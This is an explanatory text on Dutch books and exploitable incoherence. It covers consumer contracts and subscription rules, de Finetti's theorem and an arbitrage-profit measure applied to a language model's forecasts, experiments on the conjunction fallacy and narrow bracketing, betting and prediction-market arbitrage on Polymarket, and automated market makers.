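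Heidhues and Kőszegi cite evidence for a less favorable view. Skiba and Tobacman found that most payday borrowers eventually default, but only after paying a lot to keep the loan going. Someone who foresaw the default would have defaulted sooner and saved the fees, so their calculations suggested that borrowers are partially naive. Allcott and colleagues reply that a borrower might also keep renewing because she hopes for a good paycheck, and default when it doesn't come.

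### When competition protects customers

If one adversary charges $45 to swap the $110 back for $100, another can offer the same swap for $44. As more adversaries compete, the fee falls toward the cost of handling the trade. The first fee falls in the same way, so the present-biased agent can swap back and forth and lose almost nothing.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive economy, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behavior, even if they are completely wrong. Their preferences can also change over time, but must be time-separable, meaning roughly that what a person gets from consumption in one period doesn't depend on consumption in another. A monopolist could still exploit these consumers.

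The theorem doesn't rule out every bad decision. Someone who plans to save for retirement but then spends the money at fair prices has not made a losing series of trades, although her earlier self would be unhappy with the result.

In a 2004 version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson found that when trading is costly, losing sequences of trades are plausible only if people have inaccurate beliefs about their future behavior. This fits the gym members fairly well, since canceling took some effort and they probably expected to do it sooner than they did.

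The gyms had competitors. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 clubs in the Boston area and found that 82 let people pay per visit, so the cheaper option was usually on the same price list as the expensive one. Competition helps customers less when they are wrong about which contract is cheaper for them.

Credit contracts are a harder test, because lenders compete before the borrower signs, but she pays the penalty after she has committed to one of them. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that a competitive market still produces contracts with a large penalty for any delay. This is consistent with the theorem, because if competition removes the lenders' profits, they return the penalty income they expect to borrowers through cheaper initial terms. A borrower can then be badly off because she borrows too much and repays at the wrong time, even though no lender makes money from her overall.

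Competition may also do little to help customers whom firms can identify as naive. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) argue in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* that a firm is more willing to waste resources on exploiting a customer's mistakes when it knows she is naive, whether or not it has competitors.

In Indiana, the payday lender and its main competitors all charged the highest fees the law allowed. Competition had not pushed prices below the legal limit, but this could be because small loans are expensive to provide. In the subscription market, some companies now sell subscriptions to a service that finds and cancels people's unwanted subscriptions.

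### The rules on canceling

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that would have made canceling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. The court objected mainly to the procedure the FTC had followed, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026). In March 2026, the FTC began again by asking the public whether a new rule is needed. It was still at this stage in May, according to Mondaq's *Spring Cleaning Your Subscription Practices* (2026).

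The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still requires online sellers to disclose the terms, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges, though it doesn't define "simple". Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over its Prime subscriptions, and the FTC alleges that canceling Uber One within 48 hours of a billing date can take 32 actions on 23 screens (Mondaq, *FTC And State AGs Continue To Scrutinize Subscription Practices*, 2026).

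Some states have passed stricter laws, and New York City has adopted its own click-to-cancel rule. Starting October 1, 2026, subscriptions there must be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

Easier canceling should help people who procrastinate. The naive gym member with a β of 0.7, who saves $1 a day by canceling, puts off canceling when it takes $15 worth of effort, but would do it today if it took less than about $2.33 worth. An easy cancel button doesn't help someone who has forgotten about the subscription, so Einav and colleagues considered a rule that would end a subscription every six months unless the customer chose to renew it. They estimate that the rule would remove 45% of the extra revenue if customers fail to cancel because of inattention, and 48% if they fail to cancel because of the effort involved.

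## Computing a sure profit from stated probabilities

When an agent states probabilities, an adversary can calculate whether any set of bets at those probabilities makes a sure profit, which bets to place and how much they earn. A gym, by contrast, profits from its customers' mistakes only if it guesses them correctly. The calculation gives the loss the agent would take if it traded at its stated probabilities, which it might not do for several reasons.

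### De Finetti's theorem for a list of events

Suppose an agent gives probabilities for two events, "rain in Boston tomorrow" and "rain in Boston but not in New York". These events divide the possible futures into three outcomes: rain in Boston only, rain in both cities, and no rain in Boston. Mathematicians call these outcomes atoms because the two events cannot divide them any further.

The agent's stated probabilities are coherent if each atom can be assigned a probability of at least zero so that the atoms' probabilities add up to 1 and the stated probability of each event equals the sum for its atoms. By de Finetti's theorem, probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

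The theorem works in both directions, so a search for Dutch books is a complete test. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, if the search finds none, no further test of the same answers can show that they break the laws of probability.

If the stated probabilities fit some distribution, no combination of bets at those prices can make money in every atom. Each bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so every combination does too, but a combination that made money in every atom would have an average profit above zero. The converse follows from the calculation of the adversary's best bets.

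### Finding the best set of bets

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit guaranteed in every outcome, per unit of total stake. For stated probabilities p, it is

ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | One of the n events on the list |
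| j | One of the m atoms |
| pᵢ | The agent's stated probability for event i |
| Mᵢⱼ | 1 if event i happens in atom j, and 0 if it doesn't |
| bᵢ | The adversary's stake on event i, negative if the adversary bets against it |

If the adversary buys a $1 ticket on event i at price pᵢ, it gains 1 − pᵢ when the event happens and loses pᵢ when it doesn't. The sum is the adversary's total gain or loss from all its bets in one atom. The minimum over atoms is its worst result, and the maximum is over the bets it could choose to make that worst result as good as possible. The value is never below zero because the adversary can always bet nothing.

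Total stakes must be limited because the adversary could otherwise double any sure profit by doubling every bet. A stake here is the amount a ticket pays out, not its price, so the result isn't a rate of return on money invested.

The problem is a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it. The software treats the guaranteed profit as one more unknown and maximizes it, while requiring the bets to earn at least that much in every atom. The number of atoms can grow quickly. If the events concern which of four ranges a stock's daily return falls in, there are four atoms for one day and 256 for four days.

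In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model gave probabilities for a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave 0.4000 for the range from −1 up to 0, 0.3833 for 0 up to 1, and 0.8167 for −1 up to 1. The two narrow ranges don't overlap and together make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

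Suppose the adversary buys a $1 ticket on each narrow range and sells a $1 ticket on the wide one. It pays 78.33 cents and receives 81.67 cents, so it starts 3.34 cents ahead. If the return falls in either narrow range, the adversary collects $1 on one ticket and pays $1 on the ticket it sold. If the return falls outside both, nobody collects anything, so the adversary keeps the 3.34 cents in either case.

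The three tickets have a total stake of $3. For a total stake of one unit, the adversary bets a third of a unit on each event and makes a sure profit of about 0.0111 units. The model gave probabilities for 14 events, but the best set of bets uses only these three.

### Why the profit equals the largest error

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the agent's probabilities are from coherence. The three stock probabilities become coherent if the first two rise to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and the third falls to 0.8056. Each moves by about 0.0111, the same as the profit. Any coherent forecast must move at least one probability by that much, because the three changes together have to close a gap of 0.0334.

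The arbitrage profit always equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, if we measure distance by the largest difference in any single probability. If a coherent forecast is correct and its largest difference from the stated probabilities is d, then no $1 ticket is mispriced by more than d, so an adversary with one unit to stake can earn at most d on average. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so the arbitrage profit is also at most d. This holds for every coherent forecast, including the nearest one.

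Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to show that the adversary can earn this much. The theorem is easiest to understand as a game in which the adversary chooses bets and an opponent chooses probabilities for the atoms to keep the adversary's average profit low.

If the opponent goes first, the adversary stakes everything on the event whose stated probability is furthest from the opponent's and earns exactly that difference. The opponent's best choice is then the nearest coherent forecast. If the adversary goes first, the opponent puts all the probability on the atom that is worst for those bets, and the adversary earns its guaranteed profit. The theorem says that the order makes no difference in a game like this, so

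ℓ(p) = min over π of [ max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ],

where π is a distribution over the atoms and (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability it gives to event i. This also proves the other half of de Finetti's theorem. If the stated probabilities aren't coherent, the nearest coherent forecast is some distance away, and the adversary can earn that distance.

This second formula, called the dual, makes some results easy to see. If an agent gives 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.5 and 0.5. Each probability is off by 0.1, so the agent loses 10 cents per dollar of total stake. Rounding coherent probabilities to four decimal places moves each by at most 0.00005, so it can't create a profit larger than 0.00005 of the total stake. The agent from the M-Phi post, which gave 1/1,001 to each of 1,000 outcomes, creates an arbitrage profit of only about a millionth of the total stake,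 because raising each probability by about that much makes the forecast coherent.

Bad forecasts can still get a low score. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be coherent. Similarly, Hájek points out that losing a penny for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars. The score also depends on which events are listed. Adding events can raise it but never lower it, because the adversary can ignore the new ones.

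### A book against a planned change of mind

Even if an agent's probabilities are coherent today, the adversary can make a sure profit if the agent plans to revise them in the wrong way. To do this, the adversary uses a conditional bet, which goes ahead only if some condition is met and otherwise refunds the buyer. The price the agent considers fair for such a bet is its conditional probability.

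Let E be rain on Saturday morning and H the postponement of that afternoon's match. An agent gives E a probability of 0.5 and H given E a probability of 0.5, but it plans to give H a probability of only 0.4 once it sees the rain. The adversary makes three bets with it.

1. Today, it sells the agent a $1 ticket on H for 50 cents, with a refund if it doesn't rain.
2. Today, it also sells the agent a ticket that pays 10 cents if it rains, for 5 cents.
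3. If it rains, it buys a $1 ticket on H from the agent for 40 cents.

The table gives the agent's gain or loss in cents.

| Bet | No rain | Rain, match postponed | Rain, match played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket on H | 0 | +50 | −50 |
| Small ticket on E | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Later sale of a ticket on H | 0 | −60 | +40 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The conditional ticket and the later sale earn the adversary 10 cents if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Adding the small ticket on rain makes the profit 5 cents in either case. In general, the sure profit on $1 tickets is the probability of E times the difference between the conditional probability and the planned later price. If the planned price were above the conditional probability, the adversary would buy the ticket on H first and sell it later.

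The philosopher David Lewis proved that any updating rule other than conditionalization leaves an agent open to a book of this kind. Conditionalization means that after learning E, the agent's new probability for H is its old probability for H given E. According to Hájek, Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that conditionalizing protects the agent from such a book.

An agent that foresees the third bet might refuse the first two. Rabinowicz describes Skyrms's reply, which uses a persistent adversary like the one the coffee drinker met. Suppose the adversary adds a one-cent reward to each bet and will offer to buy a ticket on H after rain even if the agent refuses both bets today. The agent can't prevent the later offer and expects to accept it. It considers today's bets fair, so the two rewards raise its expected profit by two cents whatever it does about the later offer, and it takes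 the bets. It then loses 3 cents if the morning is dry and 2 cents if it rains.

Philosophers disagree more about what this book proves than about the one with simultaneous bets. Hájek reports David Christensen's comparison with a married couple who hold different probabilities. They can jointly lose money to a bookmaker without either being irrational, and perhaps the same is true of one person whose probabilities differ between Monday and Saturday.

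The adversary also has to know in advance how the agent plans to revise its probabilities. If the agent changes its mind without warning, the adversary doesn't know whether to start by buying or selling the ticket on H, and could find the winning bets only by luck.

Conditional bets can also be a poor guide to conditional beliefs. In an example Hájek adapts from Colin Howson, you think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know, because the agency is good at hiding it. But you should still pay a lot for a bet that pays out if you know about the spying and is called off if there is none, because the bet takes effect only once you find out that the CIA is spying on you, and you then win.

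### Betting on a conjunction

Experimenters have tested whether people follow a simple law of probability when they bet: two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

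Joachim made the same mistake when he assigned probabilities of 60% and 30% to the two claims about Sarah. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both claims, so his arbitrage profit is 15 pence per pound of total stake.

But the students may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because it appeared alongside the longer answer. On that reading, their answers break no rule, and an adversary who tried to exploit them would face a dispute over what the tickets meant.

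Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), used bets and clearer wording to reduce this ambiguity. People made the mistake as often when betting as when judging probabilities. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, also tried to prevent the misreading in a betting experiment and still found that people often made the mistake.

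Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They gave the Linda problem to 361 students, who answered alone or after discussing it in pairs or groups of three. Some students received $2 for filling in the sheet, while others were told that there was a correct answer and that choosing it would earn them $4. The table gives the share who committed the fallacy.

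| Students answered | Flat $2 | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| After talking in pairs | 48% | 13% |
| After talking in threes | 26% | 10% |

A third of the students who worked alone for the $4 reward still committed the fallacy, so Charness and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that it is of no serious concern for economics. Telling students that a correct answer exists may also have reduced errors, by suggesting that the question was a logic puzzle. The error rate also depends a lot on wording. When the experimenters removed the word "single" from Linda's description, the rate for students working alone for the flat $2 fell from 58% to 36%, about as much as it fell with the $4 reward.

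The type of reward may explain part of the disagreement with the betting studies. In Charness and colleagues' study, a wrong answer always cost students $4. But someone who bets that Linda is a feminist bank teller, instead of betting at the same stakes that she is a bank teller, is worse off only if she is a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The person has chosen a worse bet but may never notice. To turn the mistake into a Dutch book, an adversary would have to sell the person the feminist bank teller bet and buy the bank teller bet from them at a lower price.

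### Two gambles on the same page

Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, from 1981, comes closer to showing a realized loss. In the version in Rabin and Weizsäcker's *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), people make two choices on the same sheet of paper, and both count toward their payment.

- Choose between a sure gain of £2.40 (A) and a 25% chance of gaining £10 (B).
- Choose between a sure loss of £7.50 (C) and a 75% chance of losing £10 (D).

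Many people prefer a sure gain but will gamble to avoid a sure loss, so they choose A and D. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50. B and C are better by 10 pence either way, so economists say they dominate A and D.

| Experiment | Stakes | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
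| Tversky and Kahneman | Small, real | 60% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Large, hypothetical | 73% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker | Small, real | 28% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker | Small, hypothetical | 34% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker | Large, hypothetical | About 60% |

People who choose A and D aren't certain to lose money, since they have a 25% chance of finishing ahead. But an adversary could make a sure profit from their choices. Suppose a person holds B and C, and a single draw decides both B and D. If the person swaps B for A and C for D, as their choices suggest they would, they end up 10 pence worse off whatever the draw. The 28% of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants who chose A and D with real stakes gave up 10 pence each on average, even though they didn't start with B and C or make any swaps.

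Rabin and Weizsäcker attribute the mistake to narrow bracketing, which means making each choice without regard to the others. They tested this by offering people the four combinations directly. In the laboratory, nobody chose A and D, and in a survey of the US population only 6% did, compared with 66% when the choices were separate. Showing the combinations helped less in another pair of choices from the survey, where the share who chose a dominated combination fell only from 50% to 29%. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they don't understand why.

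Their statistical model estimates that people make about 89% of these decisions with narrow brackets. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk, but the effect of showing the combinations doesn't depend on that assumption.

### When a probability is not a price

Attitudes to risk also make it harder to convert a probability into a price. Suppose a woman believes that a coin is fair but, because she dislikes risk, would pay at most 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same for tails. An adversary who mistook these prices for her probabilities would calculate a sure profit of 5 cents per dollar of stake. To collect it, the adversary would have to buy both tickets from her. But selling a ticket she doesn't own exposes her to a possible $1 payout, so she might ask 55 cents for each, which would leave the adversary with no profit.

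She is less safe if she already owns both tickets and judges each one separately. She might then sell each for 45 cents, giving up a certain dollar for 90 cents, even though her beliefs are coherent. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's restatement of de Finetti's theorem, anyone who brackets narrowly and isn't risk-neutral will choose a dominated combination from some series of gambles. When the gambles are independent, two choices are enough for this to happen to almost anyone whose attitude to risk changes with the amounts involved.

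The difference between her buying and selling prices is called a spread, and it protects incoherent agents too. Suppose an agent buys a $1 ticket only at a price at least s dollars below its stated probability, and sells one only at a price at least s dollars above it. This reduces the adversary's profit by s dollars for every dollar staked. The arbitrage profit is therefore also the smallest margin that protects an agent from a sure loss. For the three stock probabilities, a margin of 1.12 cents on each $1 ticket is enough. The agent in the rain example needs 10 cents.

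Many people already have a margin of this kind because their selling prices exceed their buying prices, a gap that can also protect them from the preference-reversal pump. A small arbitrage profit is therefore weak evidence of what anyone could win. Andrews and Sarkar say that nobody can trade on the forecasts they study, and that their "profits" measure incoherence rather than financial returns.

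A person's price can also depend on the size of the bet. Rabinowicz traces this observation to Kant, who remarked that someone willing to bet one ducat on a belief may hesitate to bet ten. The program assumes that the agent will trade at the same rate for any stake and on either side of the bet.

It also assumes that an agent that accepts each bet separately will accept them all together. Hájek calls this the package principle and gives two reasons why a sensible person might reject it. Two small prizes may together buy a bus ticket that neither could buy alone, so the pair is worth more than the two prizes valued separately. Placing one bet can also change the chances of winning another. A man may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood, because she hates him betting on politics.

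Skyrms once suggested that anyone open to a Dutch book must be logically confused, because the person accepts the bets one by one but would reject them as a package. Rabinowicz disagrees, arguing that an agent can find each bet fair and the whole set unattractive without making a logical mistake. He compares the bets to cutlery, where a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork together are more useful than two knives.

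But this protects an agent only if it considers the bets together. Many of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants didn't do so, even when both choices were on one page.

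## Sure bets in betting exchanges and prediction markets

When people post prices separately, a bettor can sometimes guarantee a profit by trading with several of them, even if no one person's prices guarantee a loss. Bettors call this a sure bet. Bookmakers and prediction markets post prices at which they will trade, so an adversary should find it easier to profit there than from answers on a questionnaire, but in practice most of the profit disappears before anyone can collect it.

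### Two bookmakers and one tennis match

Suppose Ann is playing Beth at tennis, and two bookmakers quote decimal odds, the amount a winning bet returns for each $1 staked. The first offers 2.10 on Ann and 1.75 on Beth. The second offers 1.80 on Ann and 2.05 on Beth. Dividing 1 by a player's odds gives the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that player wins, which is also the probability the odds imply.

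| | Ann | Beth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bookmaker | 0.476 | 0.571 | 1.048 |
| Second bookmaker | 0.556 | 0.488 | 1.043 |
| Best price for each player | 0.476 | 0.488 | 0.964 |

Anyone who backs both players with the same bookmaker loses money, because the two tickets together cost more than the $1 that the winning ticket pays. But a bettor who backs Ann with the first bookmaker and Beth with the second pays 96.4 cents and receives $1 whichever player wins.

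To get the same return whoever wins, the bettor divides the money in proportion to the implied probabilities. With $100, the bettor puts $49.40 on Ann and $50.60 on Beth. Either result returns about $103.73, a profit of $3.73.

Real margins are usually smaller. *Optimal Mark-up and Arbitrages in the Betting Market* (2012) reports that sure bets appeared daily among online bookmakers and returned 1.14% before costs, while the average bettor could expect to lose 5.67%. It argues that bookmakers who dislike risk should keep adjusting their odds to steady their profits, which creates sure bets. For example, a bookmaker that has taken too many bets on Beth might raise its odds on Ann to attract bets on her, even if it still thinks her chances are the same.

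### Where the margin goes

Suppose the bet on Beth is on a betting exchange, a site where customers bet against one another and pay commission on their winnings. A 5% commission cuts the effective odds from 2.05 to just under 2.00, and the profit on $100 falls from $3.73 to $2.37. If the odds on both players were equal and the sure bet returned only 1.14%, the same commission would turn the profit into a small loss.

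Bookmakers also limit stakes. If the second bookmaker accepts no more than $10 on Beth, the bettor can put only $9.76 on Ann without taking a risk, and makes 74 cents.

Delay is more dangerous, because the bettor has to place one bet first. Suppose the odds on Beth fall to 1.85 just after the bettor has put $49.40 on Ann. Betting enough on Beth to get the same payout whoever wins now costs $56.08 and locks in a loss of $1.74. If the bettor doesn't bet on Beth, the bet on Ann is an ordinary gamble.

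The two bookmakers may settle the bets under different rules, which can leave some outcomes uncovered. Suppose Beth retires injured in the second set. If the first bookmaker refunds all bets on unfinished matches and the second pays out on whoever goes through, the bettor gets back the $49.40 but loses the $50.60.

Finally, a bookmaker can refuse the customer. Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, in *New entry, strategic diversity and efficiency in soccer betting markets*, found sure bets between competing soccer bookmakers but concluded that the bookmakers' management practices stop informed bettors from exploiting them. They distinguish position-takers, which seldom change their odds and restrict informed customers, from book-balancers, which adjust their odds and impose few restrictions. The position-takers' odds are therefore the most likely to stay out of line, but these firms are also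 the least likely to accept a large bet from someone who has noticed. They can avoid the loss computed from their posted odds by closing that person's account.

### Coherent traders, incoherent prices

Prices can also conflict within a single exchange. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) gives an example from the Irish prediction market Intrade. During the 2011–2012 Republican primaries, Intrade listed "Mitt Romney to win Iowa" and "Romney to sweep the first five primaries including Iowa". It ran the two markets separately, so nothing prevented a bet on the sweep from costing more than a bet on Iowa alone.

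Joachim made this mistake about Sarah the astrophysicist, but market prices can contain it even if no trader makes it. Suppose Carol gives Romney a 30% chance of winning Iowa and a 10% chance of a sweep, while Dan gives him 60% and 40%. Both are coherent. If Carol trades only in the Iowa market and Dan only in the sweep market, the prices could be 30 cents for Iowa and 40 cents for the sweep. An adversary buys an Iowa ticket from Carol and sells a sweep ticket to Dan. The table shows what Carol and Dan gain or lose, in cents.

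| Result | Carol | Dan | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney loses Iowa | +30 | −40 | −10 |
| Romney wins Iowa but not all five | −70 | −40 | −110 |
| Romney wins all five | −70 | +60 | −10 |

Carol and Dan have each made one bet that they consider fair and might win, but together they are certain to lose money, like the married couple in Christensen's objection to Dutch books over time. Incoherent market prices are therefore poor evidence that any particular trader is incoherent.

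The prices conflict because different people, or different amounts of money, determine each one. Disagreement alone wouldn't cause this. If Carol's and Dan's opinions counted equally in both markets, the prices would be 45 cents for Iowa and 25 cents for the sweep, which are coherent. Any weighted average of coherent forecasts is coherent as long as the weights are the same for every event.

### How much traders have taken from Polymarket

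Polymarket is a large prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can look for realized losses as well as inconsistent prices. Traders buy YES tokens, which pay $1 if something happens, and NO tokens, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If a market has three possible outcomes and exactly one will occur, one of the three YES tokens and two of the three NO tokens will pay. Someone who can buy all three YES tokens for 95 cents makes 5 cents. If the YES prices add up to $1.05, the three NO tokens should cost $1.95 and will pay $2.

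Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied 17,218 yes-or-no questions from markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They first looked for times when the outcome was still in doubt and prices that should have added up to $1 were off by at least 5 cents. This happened at least once with the YES and NO prices of 7,051 questions, and in 662 of the 1,578 markets with several outcomes. These are computed losses, and some may never have been available, because the method used a token's last price for up to two and a half hours when it hadn't traded recently.

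They then searched 86 million orders for accounts that had bought or sold the right combinations within about an hour. They estimated a total profit of $39.6 million.

| What the trader did | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Bought both YES and NO on one question | $5.9 million |
| Sold both YES and NO on one question | $4.7 million |
| Bought YES on the outcomes of one market | $11.1 million |
| Bought NO on the outcomes of one market | $17.3 million |
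| Sold YES or NO on the outcomes of one market | $0.6 million |
| Traded across two logically linked markets | $0.1 million |

The most profitable account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made about $8.2 million. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time.

Using a stricter count, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $291,424 in arbitrage profit for the same twelve months, less than 1% of the earlier estimate. They counted a profit only if a trader completed a full set of tokens within ten minutes, or bought tokens within about ten seconds of using a Polymarket tool that converts them into cash and other tokens.

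The length of the window matters because prices move. Suppose a trader buys YES at 40 cents, good news raises its price to 65 cents, and half an hour later the trader buys NO at 35 cents. The pair cost 75 cents and will certainly pay $1, so the broader method would count a 25-cent arbitrage. But the trader had to risk the first 40 cents before locking in the gain, and the market never offered a sure profit at any single moment. Saguillo and colleagues also let traders leave out unlikely outcomes, and the profit isn't quite certain when they do.

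Gebele and colleagues excluded YES and NO pairs on the same question. Polymarket keeps a single list of orders for each question, where an offer to buy YES at 60 cents is also an offer to sell NO at 40 cents, so the two prices should always be consistent. The researchers checked this over a week in May 2026 and found only 20 isolated mismatches in more than 308 million messages, which they attribute to faults in the data feed. The check came more than a year after the period the earlier study covered, so some of the $10.6 million from such pairs may still have been real arbitrage.

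The lower total is the better estimate of what traders made by exploiting incoherent prices, though it excludes anyone who needed more than ten minutes to complete a set.

### Profits that have to wait

Polymarket's conversion tool works in only one direction, which makes it possible to see whether delay keeps prices incoherent. In a market with outcomes A, B and C, a NO token on A and a NO token on B together pay $1 if A or B happens and $2 if C happens. A YES token on C plus $1 in cash pays the same, and the tool lets traders exchange the two NO tokens for that combination at any time.

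Suppose NO on A costs 55 cents, NO on B costs 60 cents, and someone will pay 20 cents for YES on C. A trader buys the two NO tokens for $1.15, converts them into $1 and a YES token on C, sells that token, and has $1.20 within seconds. The trader can then use the money for another round. If the YES tokens are too cheap instead, the trader has to buy all three and wait for the result.

Gebele and colleagues reconstructed the offers available to traders during sampled hours in April and May 2026. They found 2,098 episodes in which the YES side was too cheap and only 36 in which the NO side was. Of the 624 episodes whose length they examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes.

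Tying up money until a market settles can easily cost a trader more than the pricing error is worth. If a full set of YES tokens costs 99 cents and pays $1 when the market settles in four months, the trader earns about 3% a year. Someone who can earn 4% elsewhere has no reason to correct the prices, so they can stay incoherent even when everyone can see the error.

Traders' profits fit this account. Gebele and colleagues attribute $1.086 million in profit over the whole study period to conversions and only $32,283 to complete sets held until settlement. They left out another $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes, because those trades looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary arbitrage. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024 but had fallen to about 8 cents by early 2026, probably because competition grew.

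The comparison is fairly convincing because both directions involve the same events on the same platform. An older version of Polymarket had no conversion tool and had similar numbers of errors on both sides, but it differed in many other ways. Gebele and colleagues have built a prototype of the missing conversion. If Polymarket adopted it and cheap YES sets became rare, the case would be stronger.

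No tool can convert tokens between rival platforms, and price gaps between them have been large. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) compares the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket and on Kalshi, another prediction market, in October and November 2024. Every weekly gap exceeded the roughly 2% that a trader needed to break even. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) also finds that the two prices failed to converge, although people traded $3.3 billion on Polymarket's market and over $1 billion on Kalshi's, and neither charged a fee. It attributes this to differences in settlement rules, barriers between the platforms and other limits on arbitrage.

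A trader who bought a Trump victory on one platform and bet against it on the other was relying on both to settle the same way, which isn't guaranteed. Saguillo and colleagues mention the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners but Polymarket could pay out on only one. A trader with a full set of YES tokens on Polymarket would still have received $1, but one who had backed Carlsen on one platform and everyone else on another could have lost both bets.

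### Finding the links between markets

Even when settlement is no problem, a bettor has to notice that two markets are logically linked. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election. The model marked 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check left 13 that would allow a sure bet.

One of the 13 combined a market on who would win the popular vote with another on whether the popular-vote winner would become president. Its prices were inconsistent 6,630 times. But across the linked pairs, the maximum profit per opportunity averaged only about $100, and the inconsistencies appeared mostly when few people were trading. Traders made about $95,000 from them in total. The inconsistencies may have lasted because finding them and trading quickly enough was seldom worth the trouble.

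A combinatorial market lets people bet on combinations of many linked events, such as "Democrats win Pennsylvania and Ohio, and Republicans win Florida". Exchanges struggle to run such markets because a person who wants an unusual combination will rarely find anyone to take the other side. An automated market maker solves this problem with a program that quotes a price for every bet and sells to anyone who wants it, but its operator needs to know how much it could lose.

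### Hanson's market maker

The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule sets prices with a cost function. Let qᵢ be the number of $1 tickets that the program has sold on outcome i, and let b be a number that controls how slowly prices move:

C(q) = b × ln(Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b)).

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next small fraction of a ticket on outcome i is

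pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b).

These prices are all positive and add up to 1. For two outcomes, the price formula is the logit formula for a noisy chooser, with the number of tickets sold in place of value and b in place of noise.

Suppose b is 100 and the tennis match opens at 50 cents for each player. A trader who buys 50 tickets on Ann pays $28.09, about 56 cents each, and raises her price to 62 cents. If traders keep buying, the price approaches $1, so the program loses money mainly on the early, cheap tickets. However many tickets it sells, it can't lose more than b × ln 2, or $69.31.

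With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the maximum loss is b × ln n, which grows slowly as n increases. A 64-team knockout basketball tournament has 63 games and 2⁶³ possible results, but its maximum loss is only 63 times that of one tennis match, or about $4,367.

The price of any combination is the sum of the prices of all the results in which it wins. All the prices therefore come from a single probability distribution, so no Dutch book exists against them. But the program would have to add up about nine quintillion numbers, and a linear program that searched for Dutch books would also have to allow for every result.

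No shortcut is likely to work in every case. Suppose two complicated bets each cost 60 cents. The prices are incoherent if the bets can't both win, but deciding whether two arbitrary logical statements can both be true is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is always fast. Computing exact prices under Hanson's rule is at least as hard as counting the outcomes that satisfy a logical formula.

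### Removing arbitrage step by step

The usual compromise is to run a separate market maker for each small group of bets. This is fast, but it brings back the Iowa problem and raises the maximum total loss, since each market maker can lose money separately.

Dudík and colleagues keep the separate markets and add a program that searches for certain kinds of inconsistency. This approach is called constraint generation because the program adds a rule about prices only when it finds the rule broken. One such rule is that a bet on a sweep can't cost more than a bet on a win in Iowa.

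Suppose Iowa is at 30 cents and the sweep at 40, each with its own market maker and a b of 100. Acting as the arbitrageur, the program buys about 22 Iowa tickets for $7.15 and sells the same number of sweep tickets for $8.26, which brings both prices to 34.8 cents. The operator is trading with itself, so it receives no cash, but its maximum loss falls by the $1.11 difference. The program then looks for the next broken rule.

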